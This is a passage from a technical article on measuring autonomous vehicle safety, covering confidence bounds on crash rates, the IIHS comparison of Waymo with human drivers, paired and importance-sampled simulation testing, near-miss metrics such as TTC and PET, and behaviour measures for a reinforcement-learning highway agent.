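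A fleet with no crashes has an observed rate of zero, but the true rate may be higher. With a crash rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a crash is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives λn = 2.996, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. For the two-sided interval used above, the upper bound is about 3.7/n.

Electrek reported in July 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 380,000 miles without a supervisor. Even if they had not crashed in any of those miles, the upper bound on their crash rate would be one per 127,000 miles, about twice the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers in the study described below. Those drivers would have had about 1.5 such crashes in 380,000 miles, with a 21% chance of having none.

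Comparing fatal crash rates takes far more driving. The human drivers in the same study were involved in one fatal crash per 45 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it has a lower rate.

### The IIHS comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, compared driverless Waymo vehicles with human drivers in four urban areas. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Waymo's vehicles had 64 crashes in 49.957 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

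They started with 1,692 reports from all companies and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded 239, some for more than one reason: 88 had not happened on a public road, 76 were not crashes (for example, a parking gate arm touching the car), and in 107 the automation was not driving. They kept incidents in which a human supervisor had taken over only to avoid an imminent crash. Another two incidents had narratives too incomplete to judge.

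The researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the remaining 736 incidents to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159. Of these, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, and 64 of the 89 happened with nobody in the driver's seat.

The human rate came from police records in Arizona, California and Texas. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways at the time, so Teoh and colleagues excluded freeway and interstate crashes and mileage from the human data. The table below adds exact Poisson intervals calculated from their counts.

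| Area | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 (0.75–1.56) | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 (1.01–2.30) | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 (0.43–2.53) | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.56 million | 2 | 3.60 (0.44–13.02) | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 (0.99–1.64) | 4.06 |

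Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate only in Austin. The paper puts the difference at 3%, while IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives 4%, probably because of rounding. This discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, because Waymo's Austin rate is based on two crashes, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it.

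For the whole sample, the ratio of the two rates is 0.32. An approximate 95% interval for a ratio R based on a and b crashes is:

R · exp(±1.96 · √(1/a + 1/b))

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the Waymo count, because there were only 64 Waymo crashes, compared with about 900,000 human ones. The formula gives an interval of 0.25 to 0.40, which matches the one the researchers report and corresponds to a reduction of 60% to 75%.

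The human count includes each vehicle involved, so a crash between two human drivers adds two to the total. This is the right comparison for a fleet, since each crash involving a Waymo vehicle adds one to Waymo's total. Dividing the number of human crashes by the same mileage would give only about 2.2 per million miles and understate Waymo's advantage as about 40%.

Some of the results by crash type rest on very few events. Waymo vehicles rear-ended other vehicles at a rate 91% below that of human drivers, based on two crashes. They were rear-ended at a rate 40% below that of human-driven vehicles, but the interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so there may be no difference. For crashes with cyclists, three events gave a ratio of 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69.

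### Differences between the roads

The human mileage covers whole urban areas, whereas Waymo's cars drove in only part of each. In the San Francisco area, for example, the human mileage includes Oakland, while the robotaxis stayed roughly within San Francisco itself. Roads with a limit of 25 mph or less accounted for 48% of Waymo's crashes and 8% of human drivers' crashes, while roads with limits above 45 mph accounted for none of Waymo's and about 20% of human drivers'. A larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark (41% against 27%). Teoh and colleagues had no mileage broken down by speed limit or light, so they could not compare rates under matching conditions.

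The mix of cities matters very little. At each city's human crash rate, Waymo's mileage would have produced about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, or 67% fewer, which is close to the published 68%. This check corrects only for the choice of city, not for the choice of streets within it.

The human mileage may also contain errors. The federal estimate for Phoenix fell from 24.3 billion miles in 2023 to 19.8 billion in 2024, while the estimate for San Francisco rose from 8.2 billion to 10.5 billion. The researchers suspect a data error or a change in state reporting, but found that these changes did not alter their conclusions.

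Injury rates also depend on how many people are in the vehicles. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than the human rate, partly because 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles were empty, which left fewer people to hurt. The part of the reduction due to empty vehicles may benefit the public, but it isn't evidence of better driving, and extra traffic from empty robotaxis could cancel it out.

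### Under-reporting and the human benchmark

Human drivers fail to report many crashes. According to a federal estimate that Tesla cites, the police never hear of 60% of crashes with property damage only and 32% of those with injuries. Robotaxi companies had to report any physical contact throughout the IIHS study period. Comparing the raw counts would therefore make robotaxis look more dangerous than they are.

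The IIHS figures show how large this effect is. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes, regardless of severity, gives 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% above the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers were confident a person would report gives 0.5 per million, or 88% below the human rate. The published figure of 68% below also counts the 39 "maybe" cases.

This reduction depends heavily on judgement, so it deserves some suspicion. The three researchers settled a case when at least two of them agreed, and discussed the rest. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement, which appeared in 16% of the rejected cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the accepted cases. The overall conclusion is also hard to overturn, because Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if about 139 of the 308 rejected crashes should have been counted.

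Waymo's researchers have usually handled under-reporting by adding an estimate of the missing crashes to the human total. This assumes that the crashes people fail to report resemble the minor ones in the robotaxi data. Another method is to compare only serious crashes or those with airbag deployments, which are harder to leave unreported, but there are far fewer of them.

Reconciling these differences is a key recommendation of the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), which Scanlon and colleagues published in 2025. It describes the difficulties of comparing past crash rates of automated vehicles and human drivers, and ways to overcome them. Teoh and Kidd helped write it, as did researchers who work on Waymo's own comparisons. Teoh and colleagues cite the checklist to support conservative choices such as counting every "maybe" against Waymo.

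They also warn that reading narratives one by one will become impractical as fleets grow. They recommend that companies report mileage by month, place and mode of operation. At present, even an independent study has to rely on the operator for the mileage in its collision rate. They also recommend that each federal record state who or what was driving immediately before impact, and would like the database to mark one primary record per crash and use the same injury scale as police records.

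Researchers also disagree about which human driver to compare with. Teoh and colleagues consider the average across all drivers, including bad ones, a legitimate measure of how people actually drive, but say that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a vehicle safe. Waymo's model of an attentive driver is a stricter standard.

The age and equipment of the cars also affect the comparison. Tesla reports that FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions on non-highway roads than people driving Teslas with active safety features, and 71% to 90% fewer than people driving older Teslas without them. Part of the larger reduction may come from the newer cars. FSD runs with a driver ready to take over, so both figures measure the system and its supervisor together.

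For a national benchmark, Tesla divides total US mileage by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed. The federal figures have no matching split between highways and other roads, so Tesla applies the ratio from its own manually driven fleet. This assumes that the average American's crashes split between road types the same way Tesla drivers' crashes do. Koopman considers Tesla's benchmark too high for comparable vehicles.

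### The latest Waymo figures

Waymo published figures on 24 September 2026 covering more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June. Its vehicles had 82% fewer injury crashes than the company's human benchmark, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, regardless of fault. The company estimates that its vehicles avoided 841 injury crashes.

Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance, or 0.68 and 3.8 per million miles. The IIHS rates were 0.28 and 1.49. Waymo's figures are about two and a half times as high for both its cars and human drivers, so the reductions are almost the same, at 82% and 81%. The wider definition of a crash probably explains much of the gap between the two Waymo rates. For human drivers, correcting for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported would raise the IIHS rate only from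 1.49 to about 2.2. The rest of the gap may come from differences in the areas and streets that each comparison covers.

The figures for the worst crashes are less certain. Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries, or 35 fewer, on an earlier version of its safety page with data to December 2025. This implies about three such crashes, compared with 38 expected at the benchmark rate. A Poisson interval for three crashes runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be from 77% to 98%, even if the benchmark is exact.

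No comparable rate exists for Tesla's driverless robotaxis. They had driven 380,000 miles as of July, less than Waymo had driven in Austin alone by the end of 2024, and the interval for Waymo's Austin rate was too wide to be useful.

### Repeated seeds in simulation

In a simulator, an evaluator can repeat the same route as often as necessary. The simulator generates its random choices, such as when a pedestrian sets off, from a number called a seed. Running each route with several seeds shows whether a crash happens every time or only with certain timing.

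Repeated runs of one route do not provide as much information as runs of different routes. If a junction is badly placed for a policy, the policy may crash there under every seed. With m runs per route and a correlation ρ between their results, n runs are worth roughly:

n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Twenty routes with five seeds each make 100 runs. If ρ is 0.5, these runs estimate the average collision rate about as precisely as 33 independent runs would. An evaluator with time for only 100 runs would learn more about that average from one run on each of 100 different routes.

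Training also involves random choices, so two policies from the same method can drive differently. Suppose a researcher trains three policies with the same method and finds collision rates of 1%, 2% and 6%. Their average is 3%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Testing each policy on a million more routes would hardly reduce the standard error, because the sample contains only three trained policies. Researchers therefore need several training runs to support a claim about a training method, though not a claim about one finished policy.

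### Pairing runs on the same routes

To compare two policies, the evaluator should run both on the same routes with the same seeds. Suppose policy A crashes on 40 of 1,000 routes and policy B on 25, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If the two sets of routes were separate random samples, the 95% interval for the difference would be −0.05 to 3.05 points, so B's advantage might be due to chance.

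Now suppose that both policies drove the same 1,000 routes:

| | B crashes | B does not crash |
|---|---|---|
| A crashes | 20 | 20 |
| A does not crash | 5 | 955 |

The 20 routes on which both policies crash are probably just hard, and they do not help to separate the policies. The comparison depends on the other 25 crashes, of which A had 20 and B had 5. If the policies were equally good, each of these crashes would be equally likely to be A's or B's, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 0.4% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's exact test. The interval for the difference narrows to between 0.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although the crash totals are the same.

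Pairing works less well if the simulated traffic reacts to the policy being tested. Once the two policies drive differently, other vehicles respond differently, and the simulator may use its random numbers in a different order. Giving each vehicle its own sequence of random numbers keeps the runs similar for longer. On real roads, no two drivers face exactly the same traffic, so studies of robotaxis have to match cities and road types instead.

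### From adversarial search to a rate

A program that searches for crashes produces them more often than ordinary driving does, so the share of its runs that end in a crash depends mainly on how the search works. Similarly, the crash rate on any test set chosen for difficulty, such as the 1,000 most interactive scenarios used by Distelzweig and colleagues, depends mainly on how the scenarios were selected.

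To estimate a rate, the evaluator has to weight each run by how common its scenario is in real traffic. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x on the road and q(x) the probability that the search picks it. With C equal to 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the estimated crash probability over N runs is:

(1/N) · Σ C(x) · p(x) / q(x)

This is importance sampling. As an invented example, suppose a search tests a policy on 1,000 cut-ins, in which another car moves into the gap ahead:

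| Gap left by the other car | Share in real traffic | Search runs | Crashes | Contribution to the real crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20 m | 98.9% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 to 20 m | 1.0% | 300 | 6 | 1.0% × 2% = 0.02% |
| Under 10 m | 0.1% | 600 | 240 | 0.1% × 40% = 0.04% |

The policy crashed in 24.6% of the search runs, but the weighted estimate of its crash rate is 0.06%, or six crashes per 10,000 cut-ins. If a car meets one cut-in every five kilometres, this rate equals one crash per 8,300 kilometres. Random sampling from traffic would need nearly 17,000 cut-ins to produce ten crashes.

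The row with no crashes is the largest source of uncertainty. By the rule of three, 100 runs without a crash are consistent with a crash probability of up to 3%. Nearly all real cut-ins fall into this row, so the overall probability could be almost 3%, about fifty times the estimate. A search that concentrates on dangerous cases therefore still has to include many ordinary ones.

The method also requires both probabilities. Traffic recordings can show how often a ten-metre gap occurs, but seldom how often three cars steer and brake in an exact sequence. An adversary that learns during the search, as in the CARS method of Xiao and colleagues, also keeps changing q. Before weighting the results, the evaluator would have to stop the adversary's training or record the probability of every choice it made. Without both probabilities, the crashes can still reveal faults to fix, but they can't be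 used to estimate how often a vehicle would crash on the road.

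## Measuring near misses

Crashes are so rare that counting them directly could take billions of miles of driving (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). Near misses are much more common. In *Fractional Collisions*, Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025) searched nearly eight million miles of data from SHRP2, a US project that fitted volunteers' cars with recording instruments. They found 33 collisions and 497 near-collisions between two road users on surface streets, excluding cases in which the volunteer's car was hit from behind. Under the Poisson model, the 95% margin is about ±34% for the collision count and ±9% for the near-collision count.

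The larger count of near misses is useful only if it correlates with crashes. A vehicle that often brakes late but always stops in time has many near misses and no crashes, while a vehicle that fails to detect cyclists may have few near misses before it hits a cyclist.

### Time to collision and required deceleration

When one vehicle follows another, time to collision (TTC) is the gap g divided by the closing speed:

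TTC = g / (v_ego − v_lead)

If the ego vehicle is no faster than the car ahead, TTC is infinite. Required deceleration is the constant braking that would just avoid contact. If the car ahead keeps its speed, the ego vehicle has to lose the whole closing speed within the gap:

a = (v_ego − v_lead)² / (2g)

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, 24 metres behind a car at 12 m/s. TTC is 24 / 8 = 3 seconds, and the required deceleration is 64 / 48 = 1.3 m/s², which is gentle braking. If the ego vehicle waits a second before it brakes, the gap shrinks to 16 metres and the required deceleration rises to 2.0 m/s².

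Now suppose the car ahead is braking to a stop at 6 m/s². It will travel another 12 metres, so the ego vehicle has 36 metres to stop and must brake at 20² / (2 × 36) = 5.6 m/s². TTC is still 3 seconds because the formula uses only the current speeds.

Neither measure detects tailgating. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s with two metres between them, TTC is infinite and the required deceleration is zero. Time headway, the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed, shows the danger because it is only 0.07 seconds. TTC can also be infinite when the ego vehicle stays in another driver's blind spot, another behaviour that Liu and colleagues want a safety test to discourage.

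Evaluators usually summarize a run by its lowest time to collision (TTC) or its highest required deceleration, although some scores, such as nuPlan's, depend only on whether TTC stayed above a limit.

### Post-encroachment time

Post-encroachment time (PET) suits paths that cross. It is the gap between one road user leaving a shared patch of road and another reaching it:

PET = t(second arrives) − t(first leaves)

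If a pedestrian clears the ego vehicle's path 4.2 seconds into a run and the vehicle's front reaches that spot at 5.4 seconds, PET is 1.2 seconds.

PET uses only what happened, so it needs no assumption about what anyone will do next, but it also cannot trigger a warning. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) make this point in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, a review of 56 sources, and conclude that no single near-miss measure is valid for every kind of conflict. PET also ignores speed. A car travelling at 3 m/s and one at 20 m/s can both have a PET of 1.2 seconds, but the faster car would do far more harm if it hit the pedestrian.

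### TTC in two dimensions

The TTC formula fails in the motorway example, where the ego vehicle drifts left at 1 m/s towards a car travelling at the same forward speed. The distance between the cars along the road is not shrinking, so TTC is infinite, although they will touch in 1.7 seconds.

A two-dimensional TTC moves both outlines forward at their present velocities and finds the first moment at which they overlap. A program can do this by repeating the overlap test at small time steps. Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, describe a quicker method from 2023, which calculates two times:

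T(lengthwise) = lengthwise gap / lengthwise closing speed

T(sideways) = sideways gap / sideways closing speed

The lengthwise or sideways time counts only if the vehicles would also overlap in the other direction at that moment. The smaller valid time is the TTC. In the drift, the sideways time is 1.7 / 1 = 1.7 seconds, and the cars still overlap lengthwise by half a length at that point, so this is the TTC.

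This method assumes that both vehicles point the same way. Behera and colleagues allow for different headings by projecting the other vehicle's size and speed onto the ego vehicle's axes. They also extend the method to lorries with trailers, whose two parts point in different directions during a lane change. In 30 simulated scenarios, their measures correctly identified 14 of 15 sideswipes, compared with 7 for the earlier method. The prediction still holds each heading constant, so it can wrongly predict a collision between two oncoming cars that are keeping to their lanes on a bend.

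### Thresholds in the Behavioral Safety Assessment

A near-miss count needs a threshold, and *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on that threshold. The assessment tested Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, in simulation. It ran 783 test cases three times each, covering 14 skills such as responding to a cut-in or turning left across traffic. The system received the true positions of other road users, so perception errors did not cause its failures.

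The researchers used required deceleration to grade most cases before the test, with limits based on recordings of human drivers. For following another vehicle, the grades are:

| Grade | Required deceleration |
|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 0.26 m/s² |
| Low risk | 0.26 to 1.91 m/s² |
| Medium risk | 1.91 to 4.03 m/s² |
| High risk | 4.03 to 7.06 m/s² |
| Infeasible | Above 7.06 m/s² |

The car-following example above is low-risk if the car ahead keeps its speed and high-risk if it brakes. The assessment leaves out trivial and infeasible cases. Its upper limit assumes a particular road friction. Theodoridis and colleagues use a limit of 8 m/s² instead, so they would call a crash avoidable if braking at 7.5 m/s² could prevent it.

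Further thresholds sort each run without a collision into one of five zones. The zones for PET are:

| Zone | PET |
|---|---|
| Aggressive | Below 1.0 s |
| Assertive | 1.0 to 1.5 s |
| Normal | 1.5 to 2.0 s |
| Conservative | 2.0 to 5.0 s |
| Ultra-Conservative | 5.0 s or more |

The pedestrian example has a PET of 1.2 seconds, which makes it Assertive. Earlier work that Liu and colleagues cite has treated a PET below 1 second as a serious conflict, used 1.5 seconds as a critical limit, and set 5 seconds as the default in conflict-analysis software. The crossing is therefore a near miss under the 1.5-second and 5-second thresholds but not under the 1-second threshold.

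For TTC, the assessment adjusts the threshold to the difficulty of the case. It calculates the lowest TTC that would result if the vehicle braked in a standard way at once, T₀, and after a typical human delay of 1.5 seconds, T₁.₅. The score is:

(ln T₀ − ln TTC_min) / (ln T₀ − ln T₁.₅)

Scores from 0 to 1 are Normal, and scores of 1.5 or more are Aggressive. For example, if the reference values were T₀ = 2 seconds and T₁.₅ = 0.5 seconds, a lowest time to collision (TTC) of 1 second would score 0.5 and one of 0.25 seconds would score 1.5. A fixed TTC limit would penalise a vehicle even if another driver had cut in so close that nobody could have kept more distance.

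### What the assessment found

Autoware passed six of the 14 skills, with a single collision in any run counting as failure. A second test put the system in traffic with unusually aggressive drivers and weighted the results to reflect normal traffic. This gave a rate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate used for comparison. One recurring cause was that Autoware did not slow down when it had right of way and another driver was clearly failing to yield.

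Near-miss measures can also reveal excessive caution. When Autoware followed another vehicle at a steady speed, its median time headway was 8.5 seconds, compared with the assessment's normal range of 0.9 to 2.2 seconds.

Two measures can disagree about the same runs. In one test, a car in the next lane moved partly into the ego vehicle's lane, and none of the 108 runs ended in a collision. The assessment applied both the adjusted TTC score and the gap ratio, which is the smallest lengthwise gap divided by the gap at the start:

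| Zone | Runs by TTC | Runs by gap ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 9 | 55 |
| Assertive | 8 | 16 |
| Normal | 18 | 18 |
| Conservative | 2 | 13 |
| Ultra-Conservative | 71 | 6 |

A small gap that is closing slowly gives a long time to collision (TTC), which probably explains much of the difference. For example, a gap of 0.2 metres closing at 0.05 m/s has a TTC of 4 seconds. In 31 of the runs, the ego vehicle's front went past the other car's rear, so the cars were briefly side by side. This counts as Aggressive under the gap ratio, however much room there was between their sides.

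The researchers set the gap-ratio limits by judgement rather than deriving them from human driving. A run is classed as Aggressive if any one measure puts it in that category, so adding a measure can raise the number of Aggressive runs but never lower it.

### Near misses and collisions in the same tests

If near misses predicted crashes across different situations, the manoeuvres with the most collisions should also have the most narrow escapes. In the assessment, they did not. The table covers five manoeuvres for which Liu and colleagues report PET:

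| Manoeuvre | Runs | Runs with a collision | Other runs with a PET below 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car turns left across the ego vehicle's path | 297 | 55.6% | 0% |
| Ego vehicle turns right | 111 | 32.4% | 0% |
| Another car turns right in front of the ego vehicle | 216 | 2.8% | 27.6% |
| Ego vehicle turns left across traffic | 273 | 2.6% | 6.8% |
| Pedestrian uses a crosswalk | 150 | 0% | 4.0% |

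An evaluator who counted only short PETs would have judged the two most dangerous manoeuvres to be the safest.

The left-turning car shows how this can happen. In the runs without a collision, the ego vehicle was already slowing when the other car began to turn, except in one run where it was stationary. The other car then cleared the path at least 1.8 seconds before the ego vehicle arrived. In 102 of the 165 collisions, the ego vehicle continued at 5 m/s after the other car began to turn, and either started braking 1.8 to 3.2 seconds later or never braked. The system almost always either responded in good time or hit the car. Required deceleration also gave little warning, since 39 of the 96 runs graded low-risk ended in a collision. It measures how hard a situation is for a driver who responds, and this system often did not respond.

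Near misses were more informative within a single manoeuvre. When another car turned right in front of the ego vehicle, all six collisions began with a TTC between 1.14 and 1.25 seconds, and the closest near misses began with a TTC between 1.21 and 1.62 seconds. When the ego vehicle turned left, collisions and short PETs came from the same range of starting conditions. A cluster of near misses can therefore help identify the starting conditions in which to look for crashes, even if comparing near-miss counts between manoeuvres is misleading.

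These results come from one system on cases chosen for difficulty, so the relationship may be closer in ordinary traffic.

### Warning before a crash becomes unavoidable

A stricter test is whether a measure raises an alarm while the driver can still act. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, replayed recorded runs and checked at each moment whether any path within the limits of tyre grip would have avoided the other vehicles, given how they actually moved. If no such path existed, the collision was unavoidable. A good measure raises the alarm by that moment at the latest, and raises none in runs without a crash.

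They simulated 5,050 drives of 400 metres on a three-lane highway, 50 of which ended in a crash, and compared three measures that differ mainly in what they assume about the next few moments:

| Measure | Other vehicles | Ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | Keep their present motion | Keeps its present motion |
| PCM | Keep their present motion | Tries to avoid a collision |
| MPrISM | One does its worst to cause a collision | Responds as well as it can |

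Recall is the share of necessary alarms that were raised, and precision is the share of raised alarms that were correct. MPrISM had the highest recall but generally the lowest precision. PCM had higher recall than TTC and about the same precision. Recall generally fell when the alarm had to come half a second or a full second earlier.

In *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*, Yan, Feng and colleagues describe two crashes that time-to-collision (TTC) missed. In one, a car cut in from the next lane, and TTC did not count it because it was not yet directly ahead. In the other, both cars moved into the same lane and the leading car was faster, so TTC was infinite. Another metric, MPrISM, detected the first crash but missed the second because it represents each car as a single circle. It also raised a false alarm during ordinary overtaking because it assumed that the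 other car would swerve into the ego vehicle.

Lowering the TTC threshold reduces false alarms but misses more crashes. For MPrISM, 0.8 seconds gave the best balance on this dataset, but it might not suit real traffic, where crashes are much rarer. Suppose a measure raises an alarm in 90% of drives that end in a crash and 1% of the others. In this dataset, it would raise 45 correct alarms and 50 false ones. At the human crash rate that Liu and colleagues use, about one in 1.3 million drives of 400 metres ends in a crash, so the measure would raise roughly 15,000 false alarms for every correct one.

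Yan and colleagues count every alarm in a drive without a crash as false, even one raised just before the driver braked hard and avoided a collision. Many of these alarms would not really be mistakes, but Yan and colleagues chose this rule because they saw no objective way to define a near miss. Their test therefore shows how well a measure predicts crashes, but not how well it detects near misses.

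### Fractional collisions

Roy-Singh and colleagues replace the threshold with a probability. Their method first identifies which road user started the conflict and when the other could have noticed it. It then simulates many possible human responses, with different reaction times and braking, and adds up the probabilities of those that end in a crash:

R = Σ p(response) · C(response)

A near miss can be counted as a fraction of a collision, equal to the share of drivers who would have crashed in the same situation. Suppose the ego vehicle cuts in at 12 m/s, 24 metres ahead of a driver doing 20 m/s who can brake at 4 m/s². The gap shrinks by 8 metres while that driver brakes to 12 m/s, which leaves 16 metres, or two seconds, to react. If 5% of drivers take longer to react, the cut-in counts as 0.05 of a collision, even if this driver braked in time. The method also estimates the severity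 of each simulated crash from delta-v, or from contact speed if the crash involves a pedestrian or cyclist.

The researchers checked the method on reconstructed scenes from SHRP2 and from dashboard cameras supplied by a company called Nexar. The last column shows what would have happened if the responding driver had never braked:

| Scenes | Real collisions | Fractional collisions | Collisions with no reaction |
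|---|---|---|---|
| SHRP2, crashes | 17 | 12.60 | 17 |
| SHRP2, near-collisions | 0 | 4.56 | 17 |
| SHRP2, total | 17 | 17.15 | 34 |
| Nexar, crashes | 131 | 72.33 | 131 |
| Nexar, near-collisions | 0 | 6.41 | 10 |
| Nexar, total | 131 | 78.74 | 141 |

The abstract's main evidence for the method is that the SHRP2 total is within 1% of the real figure, but this match depends on the mix of scenes. A typical driver would have avoided some of the real crashes, which lowers the total, and crashed in some of the near-collisions, which raises it. The researchers selected 17 of the 33 crashes and 65 of the 497 near-collisions that their search of SHRP2 had found. If the selected scenes were typical of the rest, the method would predict about 59 collisions for the full set, which had 33. On the Nexar scenes, which contain far more crashes than near-collisions, the predicted total was 40% too low.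 Roy-Singh and colleagues attribute this partly to the mix.

The researchers, who all work at Nuro, then put the company's own driving system in place of the responding driver in 205 scenes. It had 26 collisions, while the original drivers had 103 and the modelled humans 68.4. Many of the scenes were included because a driver had crashed, so the comparison with the original drivers is too favourable to the system. The modelled humans are a fairer standard, although the researchers also built the human model.

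In a re-simulation of 250,000 miles of recorded driving, Nuro's system started six conflicts that carried some risk of collision. Their combined risk was equivalent to 0.4 injury-causing collisions and 1.7 with property damage only. A count of crashes on the road might have included none of the six. The replayed vehicles can behave unrealistically, for example by accelerating, before the modelled reaction begins, which inflates the risk. The researchers accept the inflated risk because they want to find every fault, but it makes the total a poor estimate of the real crash rate.

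### Monitors that learn to predict collisions

A neural network can also learn to predict a planner's collisions from examples. Koran and colleagues added a module of this kind to TransFuser++ to estimate collision risk from video. Such a monitor can detect warning signs that no formula includes, but it may have learned patterns specific to one planner and fail on another.

The monitor's predictions also depend on the definition of a collision used in the training data. If the label covers any approach within 1.0 metre, a car that passes a parked van with 0.8 metres to spare counts as a collision. High accuracy on such labels shows that the monitor predicts close passes, but an evaluator would have to test separately whether it predicts actual contact.

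### Good driving and lucky escapes

The main failure of near-miss measures is that they can give a smooth, early response and a lucky escape the same value. Suppose a pedestrian clears the road at 4.2 seconds. One car slows gently as soon as the pedestrian appears and reaches the crossing at 6.2 seconds. Another never detects the pedestrian and happens to reach the crossing at 6.2 seconds too. Both have a post-encroachment time (PET) of 2 seconds, but the second car would have hit the pedestrian if they had set off 2.5 seconds later.

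In the Behavioral Safety Assessment, Autoware was supposed to steer away when an oncoming car drifted towards its lane, but it did not steer in any of 153 runs, and 109 of them ended in a collision. The assessment rated the other 44 runs Conservative or Ultra-Conservative based on the sideways distance between the two cars. All 24 Ultra-Conservative ratings came from runs that ended before the cars reached each other. The adjusted TTC score was stricter, with none of the 44 runs rated better than Normal.

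Recording when each car began to respond and how hard it braked would distinguish the two cars in the pedestrian example. Liu and colleagues record both, but they use them only to diagnose a result, not to decide which zone it falls in. Fractional collisions remove some of the luck by averaging over the other driver's possible reactions, but the result still depends on when that driver happened to arrive.

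Repeating a run with slightly different timing can expose that kind of luck. In one of the assessment's cases with a right-turning car, Autoware braked and avoided a collision when the starting TTC was 1.26 to 1.28 seconds. At 1.25 seconds, it hit the car without braking.

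## Measuring what a policy does in states just before a crash

A policy measure needs no test run, so it avoids the kind of luck that decided whether Autoware hit the right-turning car. Rachum and colleagues built one for their highway agent from observations recorded shortly before crashes. They use it as the example for a wider proposal, Behavior-Explainable Reinforcement Learning (BXRL), which aims to explain why trained agents keep repeating an unwanted pattern of actions.

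### Behaviours as numbers

Most methods for explaining reinforcement learning deal with a single action, a single run or the whole policy, but a recurring pattern is none of these. Rachum and colleagues give the example of a music service that plays the same song for 10% of requests. Each play is fine on its own, so a method that explains single actions would miss the pattern.

To specify a pattern, they use a behaviour measure, which in symbols is:

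m: Π → ℝ

Π is the set of all policies and ℝ is the set of real numbers. The idea of describing behaviour with numbers comes from quality-diversity search, a branch of evolutionary computation that looks for many good solutions that behave differently from one another. The search needs these numbers to tell whether two solutions differ. Lehman and Stanley introduced them in 2011, and BXRL uses them to specify what needs explaining.

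Almost anything is a behaviour measure by this definition, including the expected reward. Rachum and colleagues recommend narrower measures, which depend only on the policy's action probabilities over a fixed set of observations. For tailgating, the set contains observations with a car close ahead, and the measure is the average of 1 − π(SLOWER | o). A policy that always slows down for these observations scores 0, and one that never does scores 1.

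A measure can also be contrastive, which means that it compares two situations or two actions:

m(π) = π(a | o₁) − π(a | o₂)

m(π) = π(a₁ | o) − π(a₂ | o)

For a lane change, o₁ could be an observation with a car in the left-hand gap and o₂ the same observation with the gap empty. If a policy gives LEFT a probability of 0.3 in both, the difference is 0, so the car has no effect on its choice. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.9, the difference is −0.6. This policy responds to the car but still moves into an occupied gap too often. A policy that almost never changes lanes also has a difference near 0, so an evaluator should report both probabilities as well as the difference.

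### Six moments before six crashes

Rachum and colleagues trained their agent in HighJax, their version of an older simulator called HighwayEnv. They looked through recorded runs and picked six moments at which the agent chose LEFT, RIGHT or FASTER and crashed two timesteps later. Each action has two cases. The collision measure, m_c, averages the probability of the action over its two cases and then averages the three results:

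m_c(π) = ⅓ · (mean π(LEFT | o) + mean π(RIGHT | o) + mean π(FASTER | o))

The first LEFT case looks like this:

| Row | Present | x | y | Forward speed | Sideways speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | 1 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.373 | 0 |
| Car A | 1 | 0.057 | −0.500 | −0.089 | 0 |
| Car B | 1 | 0.086 | −0.250 | −0.091 | 0 |
| Car C | 1 | 0.133 | 0 | −0.074 | 0 |
| Car D | 1 | 0.636 | −0.500 | −0.088 | 0 |

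The numbers are scaled between −1 and 1. In the Farama Foundation's HighwayEnv source code, a value of 1 means 200 metres along the road, 16 metres across it on a four-lane road, or 80 m/s. HighJax probably uses the same scales, because the ego vehicle's speed of 0.375 in the other LEFT case would then be 30 m/s, which is HighJax's top target speed.

The first row puts the ego vehicle in the rightmost lane at 29.8 m/s. The x value in this row is the vehicle's absolute position along the road, which the program caps at 1, so it carries no information after the first 200 metres. The other rows are relative to the ego vehicle. Car A is 11.4 metres ahead, two lanes to the left and 7.1 m/s slower. Car B is 17.2 metres ahead, one lane to the left and 7.3 m/s slower. Car C is in the ego vehicle's own lane, 26.6 metres ahead and 5.9 m/s slower. Car D is 127 metres ahead and hardly matters.

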